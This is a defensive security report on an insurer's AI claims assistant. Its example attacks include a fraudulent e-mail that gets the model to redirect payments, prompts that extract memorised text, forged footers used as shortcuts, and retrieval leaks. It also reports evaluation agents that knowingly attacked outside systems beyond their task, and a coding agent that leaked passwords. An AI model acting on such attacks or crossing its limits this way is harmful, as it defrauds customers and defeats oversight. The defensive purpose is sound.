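Deduplication removes repeated text before training and takes little compute. In an e-mail archive, it should also cover the earlier messages quoted under each reply, since a message quoted in six replies appears seven times. Even after deduplication, a model can memorise something it saw only once. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* notes that near-copies can also cause memorisation, so removing only exact duplicates leaves some of the risk.

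Differential privacy limits how much any single example can affect the trained model. During training, the software caps each example's influence on the weights and adds random noise. For any result, such as the model writing a particular policy number, this guarantees that:

probability with the example ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Suppose an attacker would have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a six-digit code from a model that never saw it. Ignoring δ, training on the code with ε = 1 raises that chance to at most 2.7 in a million. With ε = 8, the limit is about 3,000 in a million, or 0.3%. If five e-mails contain the same code, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each e-mail becomes ε = 5 for the code, and the limit rises to about 148 in a million. Removing duplicates before training therefore strengthens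 the protection that differential privacy gives.

Differential privacy usually makes the model less accurate and increases the computation needed to train it. The noise tends to interfere most with what the model learns from rare examples, such as unusual claims. The loss of accuracy depends on the insurer's data and choice of ε, so the insurer would have to train the assistant with and without differential privacy to measure it.

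The insurer should first replace names, addresses and policy numbers in the fine-tuning e-mails with placeholders. The assistant can look up the real details in the database, so it doesn't need to learn them. This reduces leakage but may not end it, because a description of an unusual accident can identify a customer without her name.

### How an attacker could use these faults

Ahmed and colleagues showed that outsiders can extract memorised text from production models. The other attacks in the table are inferences from how the faults work.

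| Fault | Possible attack | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Submit a type of claim that handlers used to approve by mistake | Ordinary code that checks payments against the policy |
| Shortcut | Copy a broker's footer into a false claim | A check that the broker really sent the e-mail |
| Test leakage | A supplier trains its model on a public benchmark to win a contract | The insurer's own unpublished test cases |
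| Outdated training data | Claim under withdrawn terms soon after a policy changes | Tests of the affected claims before the change takes effect |
| Memorised text | Send the start of a document and ask the assistant to continue it | Placeholders in the fine-tuning data |

A shortcut that a stranger can copy works much like a backdoor, although nobody planted it. Checking each refund before payment limits the loss from both, but it doesn't prevent harm from memorised text, which occurs as soon as the reply is sent. If the insurer finds real customers' details in the weights, it should remove them from the training e-mails and retrain from the base model, as it would after finding poisoned data.

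## Reviewing access, permissions and network exposure

A fault in a model's weights can take months to correct, but the insurer chose its assistant's permissions and network connections and can change most of them in a day. The insurer can review these settings in this order:

| Question | Safe setting | Common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reach the model? | Only the insurer's own software, with a login, on a private network | Software that accepts anyone by default |
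| What can its accounts read and change? | One claim, read-only | A shared login with full access |
| Where are its secrets? | In a separate store that issues short-lived keys | In plain-text settings files |
| Which documents can retrieval return, and to whom? | Only those that the customer may see | One search index for everyone |
| Where can it send data? | A short list of destinations | Any address on the internet |
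| Which actions need approval? | Unusual or irreversible ones, with a second person approving | So many that staff approve them all |
| What does it log? | Inputs, tool calls and approvals, where the assistant can't edit them | Only the final replies |

No settled standard exists for checking these settings. Cunningham (2026) notes in *AI agents securing the path from intent to action* that the NCSC's published guidance on the cyber risks of agents is only interim.

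### Who can reach the model

The insurer intends for anyone to be able to e-mail the claims assistant, but the program that runs the model, the tool servers and the administrators' pages also have network addresses. A stranger who reaches the model directly avoids the e-mail filter, and one who reaches the refund tool's server can request a refund without having to mislead the model.

The usual protection is authentication, or checking a caller's identity before accepting a request. The security company Intruder used public records of website certificates to find about two million hosts with one million exposed services. The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026) reports that many of these ran with their original settings and no authentication, because the products' developers had not enabled it by default.

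Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, has no authentication of its own. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* (Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues) explains that it normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. A developer who opens it to a network has to put another server in front of it to check logins, and many forget. Similarly, SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the MCP specification recommends a standard method of authorisation but leaves authentication optional.

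A tester first tries to connect to every address in the inventory from outside the insurer's network. Only the public website and the mail server should answer. The tester then repeats the attempts from an ordinary employee's laptop, first without logging in, then with each product's default password, and then with a former employee's login. All of these attempts should fail. The tester should also search for the insurer's addresses in public scanning databases such as Shodan and Censys, which may list a server that the inventory missed.

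### What internet scans have measured

Scans suggest that many operators would fail this test, but the scans count different things. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, which are addresses where a service accepts requests. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, which requires a login before the web server passes a request on. Some of the other 98% may still have restricted access, because the software behind a web server can check a key itself.

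An AI gateway can be reachable from the internet without being open to strangers. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that passes requests from a company's applications to models from many providers and stores the keys to those accounts. Voice&Data reports that TrendAI, Trend Micro's AI security business, identified more than 23,000 LiteLLM gateways on the internet, over 3,000 of them with MCP enabled. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Wiz tested a smaller set of roughly 3,000, and nearly one in ten accepted a default administrator key or required no authentication. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) gives the count as 294 of 3,074. The rest were not all safe, since Shriki also describes a flaw in the gateway's MCP connection that let strangers bypass the login on hundreds of gateways.

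In July 2025, TrendAI's *MCP Security* reported 492 MCP servers with no client authentication or encryption. TrendAI's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* raised the count to 1,467, and 70 of these offered a tool for running database queries. People still cite the 1,467 figure in 2026, but Girnus and colleagues date it to the second half of 2025.

A newer count is much higher. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* found 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Censys had started scanning for them only on 24 April, so much of the rise probably came from finding servers that already existed. Censys asked each service for a list of its tools but never ran any of them. About 90 services advertised a tool for running commands on the computer, 145 offered e-mail or other notifications, and nine appeared to process payments. Some may have been harmless. Censys thinks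 that one server, whose configuration data appeared to contain numerous access keys, was most likely a decoy for attackers or a made-up test system.

To test whether strangers could use the models, Intruder sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,000 Ollama servers that listed a model, and 31% replied. Intruder compares this with the 18% reported in Cisco research from September 2025 and concludes that the problem is growing, though the two companies may have sampled different servers.

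Few of these studies looked for actual break-ins, but TechRadar's *Multiple OpenWebUI AI servers infected with cryptominers and infostealers* describes one that did. Researchers at Cybernews found 98 servers running Open WebUI, a chat interface for models, without authentication, and attackers had already compromised 45 of them. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that decoys run by Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Attempts began within hours of an address appearing in scan results.

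Most of these figures come from companies that sell security products and benefit from alarming totals. The 45 compromised servers are still a good reason to close an open service the same day. The larger totals don't measure how many companies have lost data.

### What the accounts can read and change

The insurer's inventory listed the assistant's database login as able to read any customer's file, because that was all anyone had seen it do. When the reviewer checks the permissions in the database itself, he finds the login can also edit every claim, because an engineer reused it from the claims handlers' program to save time. The lookup tool lets the model write its own database commands, so the model can edit claims too.

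Suppose a thief writes to the assistant, posing as a repair garage. He says the garage has changed banks and asks the insurer to update the garage's bank details on all its open claims. The assistant treats this as routine and changes the account number on 40 claims. That night the insurer's ordinary payment program pays those claims, which average £1,800 each, and £72,000 goes to the thief.

The £500 limit on refunds did not help, because the assistant never used the refund tool. Checking each payee against the claim record would not have helped either, because the assistant had changed the record. An account that can edit the records used by a safety check can defeat the check. The insurer would have to correct this permission before relying on several of its planned compensating controls.

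Under the principle of least privilege, each account gets only the access its task needs, and this task requires only reading one claim. The insurer can replace the free-form database command with a fixed lookup that returns a few fields from a single claim. The connecting code matches the sender to a claim and supplies the claim number, and the database blocks access to any other record. Staff handle changes of bank details and confirm them by calling a number already on file. The thief's e-mail might still mislead the model, but the database would reject the change.

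This makes the assistant slightly less flexible. If a customer writes about two claims from the same storm, the code has to do a second lookup after the same identity check.

To test the permissions, an engineer logs in to a copy of the database with the assistant's credentials and tries to edit an invented claim and read another customer's file. The database should return an error both times. Asking the assistant to make the change is a weaker test, because a model that refuses once may comply later.

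An access review needs to test permissions as well as read the settings, because software may fail to enforce them. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* reports that Check Point researchers found a flaw in LiteLLM that let users with minimal privileges reach administrators' functions. Check Point advises companies to confirm that users with limited roles are limited in practice.

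### Where the secrets are

The assistant's software needs passwords and keys to log in to the database, the mail system and the refund tool. Anyone who copies one can use it without going through the assistant. These secrets are safest in a secrets manager, a service that stores them encrypted, gives each program only its own and records each request. Keys that expire after an hour limit how long a thief can use them.

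Developers often put secrets in ordinary files. TrendAI examined the code of more than 19,000 MCP servers and found that 48% recommended storing secrets in plain-text configuration files or similarly insecure ones. This figure measures developers' advice, which some operators will have ignored. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* adds that secrets end up in logs, memory dumps and packaged copies of software. An MCP configuration file is especially valuable to a thief because it can hold the credentials for every data source the model uses.

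Agents create an extra risk because they can read files themselves. Udinmwen (2026), in *I leaked secrets*, describes an AI coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead collected the computer's environment variables, including live passwords, and leaked them. The insurer's connecting code should therefore add each key to a request only after the model has written the request, so the key never enters the context window.

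Testers can search the code, its earlier versions, the logs and the assistant's saved notes for strings that look like keys. Deleting a key from the current file doesn't remove it from earlier versions, so the insurer has to issue a new one and confirm that the old one no longer works. Testers can also leave a decoy key in a settings file and set up an alert for any attempt to use it.

Each tool should have its own key. Voice&Data reports that some gateways ran their MCP tools under the same cloud identity as the gateway, so a flaw in one tool could expose everything the gateway could reach. If the claims assistant's e-mail tool shared a key with the refund tool, an attacker who broke into the e-mail tool could also issue refunds to himself.

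### Agents that nobody uses

Old logins remain a risk after people stop using the agents that hold them. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* describes a 12-week study by Arrakis Security of thousands of agents in its customers' live systems. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days.

The 60-day figure probably overstates how many agents their owners had abandoned, since some agents run only quarterly. An agent that runs every 91 days would count as unused for the last 31 days of each cycle, about a third of the time. The 180-day figure avoids this problem. Arrakis sells agent security and studied its own customers, who may differ from other companies. An unused agent also gives attackers an opportunity but doesn't show that an attack occurred.

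Arrakis found that someone outside the company could start about a quarter of the dormant agents through an unsigned webhook, a web address that starts a program on request without verifying the sender. The agent would then run with whatever access it had kept. Of all the agents, 19% had keys that never expire in their configurations.

The insurer can give each agent a named owner and an end date, and check the last recorded run of every enabled agent each month. If no one claims an agent, an administrator should disable its logins first and wait a few months before deleting it, in case it is needed for an infrequent task such as producing the annual accounts. To check that access has been removed, a tester calls the agent's old web address and tries its old key.

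### Which documents retrieval can return

Retrieval usually picks the passages closest in meaning to a question, so if the insurer puts everything in one search index, a customer's question can bring up material meant for staff. Suppose the insurer adds its internal fraud guide to the index to help claims handlers. A customer then asks how the insurer decides which claims to investigate, and the closest passage is the guide's list of warning signs. Telling the model in the system prompt to keep the guide confidential is weak protection, because the passage is already in the context window and the model may repeat it.

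The safe setting labels every passage with the people who may see it and uses ordinary code to exclude passages the customer may not see before the search runs. The code should get the customer's identity from the insurer's own checks and ignore any claims made in the e-mail. Removing forbidden passages after the search also keeps them from the model, but it can leave too little to answer with. If the search returns five passages and four are forbidden, the model receives only one, even though other useful passages were available.

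The index also contains copies of document passages. If an administrator restricts or deletes a document, the copied passages may stay in the index with their old labels until someone rebuilds the index.

To test these controls, testers write a distinctive invented sentence in a document that only customer A may see, then send an e-mail as customer B that asks about it in nearly the same words. They should look for the sentence in the log of retrieved passages, because the model might receive it without repeating it. As a control, the same e-mail sent as customer A should retrieve it. They then withdraw A's permission, wait for the next update and resend A's e-mail. They should also run this test on the assistant's memory, since a note about one customer should never appear in another's context window.

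These rules don't protect the documents if a stranger can query the index directly. Girnus and colleagues found 2,500 internet-exposed servers running Chroma, a program that stores text for retrieval. They had a language model classify a sample of the documents on an isolated computer, and the categories included personal and company data. No person checked the classifications, and the researchers advise treating them with caution.

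### Where the assistant can send data

If a misled model reads something confidential, the next safeguard is to limit where the data can go. The assistant's computer only needs to reach the database, the mail system, the refund tool and perhaps an update server, so a firewall can block everything else. The e-mail tool needs its own limit, because a firewall that allows e-mail will not check the recipient. As with the stricter design for answering customers, ordinary code can take the recipient's address from the claim.

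Operators often leave outgoing connections open to make installing software easier. Even a short list of permitted services can let data out if one of them forwards requests elsewhere, as a trusted Microsoft service did in EchoLeak. DNS lookups can also carry data out, because the domain name can contain text and the request may pass through outside servers.

Testers can set up their own internet server and try to reach it from the assistant's computer by web request, DNS lookup, e-mail and through each permitted service. They should check what arrives at the server, because an error message on the assistant's computer may only mean that the reply failed to return after the data had already left.

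Test systems need these limits as much as live ones. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a set of evaluations called ExploitGym, and OpenAI intended them to work in isolation. According to Help Net Security's summary of METR's investigation, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack. One agent acknowledged in its recorded reasoning that attacking outside systems was beyond the scope of its task, but continued because other agents were doing so. The network has to enforce these limits because agents may cross them knowingly.

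The insurer's test copy of the assistant has a similar risk on a smaller scale, because testers send it hostile e-mails. If the copy still has a live login, a successful test attack could trigger a real payment. Before the first attack, testers should run the outbound checks on the copy, confirm that it has none of the live keys and send one harmless refund request to make sure no money moves.

### Approval prompts or narrower permissions

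Some actions are within the assistant's permissions but still need judgement. A refund might go to the right customer for a repair that never happened. Database permissions can't detect this, but a claims handler who reads the invoice might. Requiring a person's approval is therefore useful for large, unusual or irreversible actions.

But approval depends on the handler paying attention to each request. Suppose the assistant proposes 300 refunds a day and each takes two minutes to check properly. Checking them all would take ten hours, so a single handler will soon start approving requests without reading them. If thieves submit 20 false requests for £500 each in a month, a handler who catches 80% of them lets £2,000 through, while one who approves everything lets through the full £10,000. The records would show that a person had approved every payment, so the insurer could overestimate how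 well it was protected.

Lowering the refund tool's limit to £100 would also reduce the loss from those 20 requests to £2,000 at most, however tired the handler was. Thieves could respond by sending more requests, so the tool needs a monthly limit for each customer too. A drawback of the lower limit is that staff would have to process genuine refunds above £100 themselves.

The insurer should first narrow the claims assistant's permissions, then require human approval for the actions that remain. Code could automatically pay refunds under £100 that match the policy and go to a payee whose details have not changed recently. If that left 15 refunds a day, a handler could check them properly in half an hour. The approval screen should show the payee, the amount and the original e-mail. A summary written by the model would be less reliable, because a model misled by a letter may describe the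 request in the same misleading way.

The approver must also be someone other than the requester. *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an AI agent platform that did not enforce this rule. Anyone could register without confirming an e-mail address and then approve their own request for a permanent, powerful key. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10, and the developers have since fixed it.

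The insurer can test its handlers by mixing 50 false requests into a month's genuine ones and having the software block payment on any that a handler approves. If handlers approve 20 of them, the measured error rate is 40%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 28% to 54%. The insurer should then reduce the number of requests or narrow the permissions further before it tells handlers to be more careful. Testers should also try to call the refund tool without going through the approval screen, since the approval step can be bypassed if the tool doesn't enforce it.

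### What to log

After the thief's e-mail about the garage, the insurer would need to know which message caused the change, which claims it affected and what the old account numbers were. A log of replies would contain only a confirmation. TrendAI recommends recording every MCP tool call with the user, the tool, the parameters and the result. The insurer should also record the retrieved passages, any approval and, for each change, the previous value, so that staff can restore it.

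RAND lists shared credentials and missing audit trails among the common failures in high-risk systems, and the first can contribute to the second. If the assistant and the claims handlers use the same database login, the database's own log cannot show which of them edited a claim.

The assistant should be able to add log entries but not change or delete them. Testers can check this by using its login to try to delete one. They should also run one of their earlier attacks and give the logs to a colleague who did not see it. The colleague should be able to identify the original e-mail and list every action that followed. If the attack works through the assistant's memory, the original e-mail may be months old. An insurer that keeps logs for 30 days could investigate a payment made in May but would no longer have the March e-mail that redirected it.

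Logs can also help staff limit a loss while it is happening. An alert after three changes of bank details in an hour would have given them time to stop that night's payments to the thief. But detailed logs contain customers' letters and claims, so they need the same access limits as the database. The software should also remove passwords and keys before writing each entry.

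## Checking the settings that change a model's answers

The access review limits what the claims assistant can do, but other settings affect its decisions. These settings are part of the serving stack, which is the hardware, software and configuration that run a trained model and return its answers. The same model weights can produce different decisions on the same claim when run on different serving stacks, so a test result applies only to the stack the testers used.

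### How the same weights give different answers

The chat template, the pattern of markers that separates the parts of the context window, is easier to overlook than the system prompt. Developers train a model on one template. If an update makes the insurer's software use a different one, the model may still write fluently but follow the system prompt less reliably. An engineer can check for this by printing the exact text that reaches the model and comparing it with the developer's published template.

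Temperature controls how randomly the software picks the next token. The software divides each token's score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model has a 60% chance of referring a claim to staff and a 40% chance of paying it. At 0.5 the chance of referral rises to 69%, and at 2 it falls to 55%. At zero the software always picks the most likely token.

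Quantisation rounds the weights. If they lie between −1 and 1, an 8-bit format has 256 values about 0.008 apart, while a 4-bit format has only 16, about 0.13 apart. Common methods reduce the rounding error by scaling small groups of weights separately. The remaining error matters most when two decisions are nearly tied, so the outcomes of a few claims can change while the average score stays the same. The insurer should therefore test the quantised model it will run, not the original.

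Every stack also has a maximum input length. When an e-mail and its attachments exceed the limit, some software returns an error and some cuts the text without warning, which can remove the system prompt if it cuts from the start or the customer's last attachment if it cuts from the end. Testers can put an invented code word at each end of a long input and ask the model for both. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) suggests an alert when the input fills more than 85% of the context window. Long files can reduce accuracy even when all the text arrives, so the code-word check doesn't replace the earlier length test.

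If the insurer rented a model, the provider could change any of these settings, or the weights, without telling the insurer. Bajaj cites developers who noticed in March 2023 that GPT-4 followed instructions differently, although OpenAI had announced no update. Many companies use a gateway that switches providers after an error, but Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* points out that a worse answer arrives as a normal response, so the gateway records a success. Providers' notices may not help much. The first entry in OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected interfaces but did not specify whether answers were slow, missing or wrong.

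### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

At temperature zero, identical inputs should give identical answers, but often they don't, because computers round numbers. A floating-point number, the usual format for fractions, keeps a limited number of significant digits. A small number can therefore vanish when the computer adds it to a very large one, and the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions:

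(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

The rounding differences inside a model are usually far smaller, but they can still reverse the order of the two most likely tokens when their scores are almost equal. Everything the model writes afterwards depends on which token it picks.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why the order changes. A server processes several customers' requests together as a batch. Each of the processor's cores can calculate whole sums by itself if the batch is large. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines the partial results. The order of the additions therefore depends on how many other requests the server is handling. The calculations that produce a model's answer normally repeat exactly if the whole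 batch is the same, so the cause is not usually cores finishing in an unpredictable order, as engineers often assume.

The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the researchers replaced the standard calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

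This fix made the model slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. Thinking Machines had made little effort to optimise the fix, so the slowdown could shrink.

The insurer could probably accept that delay, since its customers don't expect an e-mail reply within seconds. But an assistant that gives repeatable answers can still be wrong, and if it refuses a valid claim once, it will refuse the same claim every time. The fix is more valuable in testing, because it removes random differences that could hide the effect of a change. If the live assistant runs without it, testers also need to repeat some cases at the busiest hour, when batches are largest.

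### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The company attributes the decline entirely to its infrastructure.

A routing fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. From 5 August, it affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated problems while others had none.

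A wrong setting on another group of servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English reply.

The remaining fault was in how the software selected tokens. It calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but a compiler, which translates code for a particular chip, converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. Two steps could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the software sometimes dropped the most probable token from consideration. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. A fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic switched to an exact search, which was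 slightly less efficient. It did not publish what share of requests this fault or the stray characters affected.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and released its changes to small groups first. Its tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and partly because the test results were too noisy. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

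A routing fault would be equally hard for the insurer to see in its overall error rate. If 0.8% of its e-mails went to a faulty server that doubled the error rate from 4% to 8%, the overall rate would rise to only 4.03%. Even if the fault affected 16% of e-mails, the overall rate would be only 4.6%. Testers should therefore send the same cases to every server and report each server's results separately.

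### Prompt changes at xAI and Anthropic

On 7 July 2025 xAI updated code behind Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the update had unexpectedly brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. To find the harmful instructions, xAI used ablations, tests that remove part of a system to see what changes.

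xAI blamed three instructions to Grok: not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI's statement, which Willison (2025) also reproduces, these instructions made Grok go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, instead of refusing. Outsiders could not check this account by repeating xAI's tests on the same system. An insurer could easily write a similar instruction about tone. Telling the claims assistant to match a customer's tone might make it more inclined to accept an angry customer's version of events.

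A comparable case from 2026 involved less harm but was harder to diagnose. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which determines how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. On 26 March it introduced a change meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, so Claude no longer had access to its reasons for earlier steps. On 16 April the company added a line to the system prompt that limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. The changes did not affect customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface.

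The reasoning bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. InfoQ (2026) reports that it appeared only in resumed sessions and that staff were using different builds from the public. Weeks of testing had also found no problem with the word limit. When engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

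A user, Stella Laurenzo, looked for changes in behaviour rather than in scores. According to InfoQ, she analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching before it edited code to editing first. Anthropic's report does not confirm all her claims, but the insurer could copy her method. For example, it could measure how often its assistant reads the policy before requesting a refund, and investigate if the rate falls.

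### Failures that no measurement detects

Bajaj uses the term "evaluation blindness" for cases where a system is failing while every measurement in use stays within its normal range. In 19 of the 36 public incidents Bajaj collected (53%), no alert fired, and someone discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a complaint.

The evidence for this figure is weak. Bajaj labelled all the incidents alone. A second person, whose research the paper cites, checked the type of failure in 20 of them and agreed every time, but he did not check whether the failures had been silent. The collection also includes the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which was conventional software. Five of the 19 silent cases belong to a category that is silent by definition, and without that category the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. The incidents come mainly from courts, regulators and the press,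 so the collection leaves out any failure that nobody has discovered.

Bajaj also proposes limits on failures. For example, a claims assistance service should have at most five failures per 1,000 requests, with serious failures counting for more. The insurer should not adopt this limit without its own analysis, because Bajaj bases it loosely on regulatory practice and makes an error in one worked example. The example says a credit system has used 50% of its allowance, but the paper's formula gives 5%.

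The concept is still useful, because the insurer can test its measurements by deliberately breaking a copy of the assistant. Engineers could cut the last page from every attachment, use the wrong chat template or send one e-mail in ten to a faulty server. If the test scores don't change and no alerts go off, the measurements would probably miss the same fault in the live system. After its 2025 faults, Anthropic similarly developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones.

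### A release procedure for the claims assistant

The insurer should treat any change to the serving stack as a new build, even if it only rewords the system prompt:

1. Pin every version so that nothing updates automatically. Record the weights' hash, the tokeniser, the chat template, the serving software, the precision, the temperature, the input limit and the system prompt under one build number.
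2. Keep a fixed set of about 800 real e-mails, with personal details replaced and correct decisions that two handlers have agreed. Include long files and conversations that customers resumed after a week.
3. Run the old and new builds on all of these cases and compare their decisions case by case.
4. Send 5% of live e-mails to the new build for two weeks. Assign customers, not single e-mails, to a build, so that each conversation stays with one build.
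5. Return to the old build if the new one reaches an error threshold that the insurer set before the release.

Suppose that the old build makes 32 errors in the 800 cases (4%) and the new one makes 48 (6%). If these results came from two separate sets of e-mails, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the insurer could not be confident that the new build was worse. Comparing the builds on the same e-mails gives stronger evidence:

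| | New build right | New build wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old build right | 744 | 24 |
| Old build wrong | 8 | 24 |

The 768 cases on which both builds were right or both were wrong don't show which is better. In the other 32, the new build introduced 24 errors and corrected eight. If the builds were equally good, each of these cases would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 would occur about 0.7% of the time (McNemar's test). The insurer should reject the new build or find out what went wrong in the 24 cases.

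To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of r, at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs roughly this many cases:

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − r²))² / r²

Here d is the share of cases on which only one build is wrong. With r = 0.02 and d = 0.04, as in the example, n is about 780. With separate sets of e-mails, the insurer would need about 1,860 for each build. Random variation makes the builds disagree more often. If d doubles to 0.08, the paired test needs about 1,570 cases, so repeatable calculations can save a lot of testing. Even with d at 0.04, a set of 200 cases would detect the rise less than a third of the time.

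The live trial is better at catching large faults. If the insurer receives 2,000 e-mails a day and the new build handles about 100 of them, handlers can check 200 decisions in the first two days. The insurer could roll back at 15 or more errors, the same threshold as in its monthly check. The trial would then catch a rise in the error rate to 10% about 90% of the time, but it would catch a rise to 6% less than a quarter of the time. Handlers should check another 200 decisions in the last two days, because a fault like Claude Code's appears only when people resume a conversation. The insurer should roll back after even one payment to an unrecorded payee, or one case of claim details sent to the wrong address.

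Rolling back requires keeping the old build ready to run, and someone should practise the switch before it is needed. Notes that the faulty build saved in the assistant's memory will remain after the switch, and the old build will read them. The software should therefore store the build number with every note, so that staff can find and check the notes from the trial.

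## Scoring and ranking the findings

The insurer's tests have produced more findings than its engineers can fix at once. A stranger's e-mail can make the claims assistant disclose a claim, and the assistant's database login can edit every customer's file. Suppose the tests also confirm that the assistant approves some refunds only because a broker's footer is present, and a scan finds a flaw in a reporting page where managers type questions about claims totals. The insurer has to rank these four very different findings.

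### What a ranking has to weigh

Likelihood is the chance that a weakness will cause harm within a given period, such as a year. For an attack, it depends on how often people try and how often they succeed. The insurer's tests measured only the success rate. Harm is the damage each event does, and reach is the number of customers or systems that one event can affect. The database login has a wider reach than a misdirected e-mail because it puts every claim at risk, while the e-mail exposes only one.

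Ease of detection matters because an attack that nobody notices can continue for months. A refund obtained with a forged footer looks like any other, so the insurer might discover the problem only in an annual audit. The cost of repair should influence which findings engineers work on first, but not how severe they are rated, because a weakness that is expensive to fix is just as dangerous.

### Scores designed for ordinary software

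The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. An assessor answers fixed questions about the attack, such as whether it works over a network, how complex it is, what login it needs and whether a user has to do something. Other questions cover the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. In version 4.0, the assessor rates this damage twice, once for the flawed system and once for other systems affected through it. A score of 9.0 or more is Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium and anything lower is Low.

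CVSS works well for the reporting page, where a particular request either returns another department's figures or doesn't. It is less suitable for an e-mail injection that succeeds 3% of the time, because the assessor can rate the attack's complexity only as low or high, and neither rating reflects how much repeated attempts help the attacker. CVSS could rate a forged broker's footer as an attack, but it has no way to score honest brokers' e-mails that lead to wrong refunds. Assessors can also disagree. Microsoft's score for EchoLeak differed from the US National Vulnerability Database's by 1.8 points.

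CVSS base scores measure severity but not likelihood. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses a statistical model to estimate, each day, the probability that attackers will try to exploit each published CVE somewhere in the next 30 days. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already used. Both help rank flaws in the insurer's packages and tool servers, where a flaw in the catalogue usually deserves attention before one with a higher CVSS score and no known attacks.

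Neither covers the weaknesses in the insurer's own fine-tuned model, which have no CVE numbers. Even flaws in shared AI software may take a long time to get one. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) found that developers' reports of security problems in AI projects were growing far faster than CVE entries, and they cite research in which disclosure through such databases took up to 392 days. CISA also requires a clear remedy, such as an update, before it adds a flaw to its catalogue. Many of the weaknesses that Alhajjar and colleagues consider only partially patchable might never meet that condition, even if many people had exploited them.

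Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. A company that runs software considers whether anyone has exploited the flaw, how exposed the system is, whether an attacker could automate the attack and how much harm would follow. The answers lead to one of four decisions, from deferring the repair to making it immediately. The insurer can answer these questions for an e-mail injection without a CVE number. But the decisions differ only in how soon to act, so they help little when no complete repair exists and the insurer has to choose among compensating controls.

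### A score for agents

The non-profit foundation OWASP, which publishes free guidance on software security, is developing a score for AI agents called AIVSS. The latest version appears to be 0.8, which Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates to 19 March 2026. AIVSS starts from a flaw's CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to what the agent can do. For example, OWASP considers an SQL injection flaw worse in an agent that can read the database and e-mail the contents to a competitor than in a passive reporting tool.

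The assessor scores each of ten factors 0, 0.5 or 1. The scores below are for the claims assistant as the access review found it, for the same assistant with narrower tool permissions and a person approving every action, and for the reporting page.

| Factor | What earns a full point | Assistant | After the changes | Reporting page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live systems without human approval | 1 | 0 | 0 |
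| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Language | Plain-language text directly drives its actions | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
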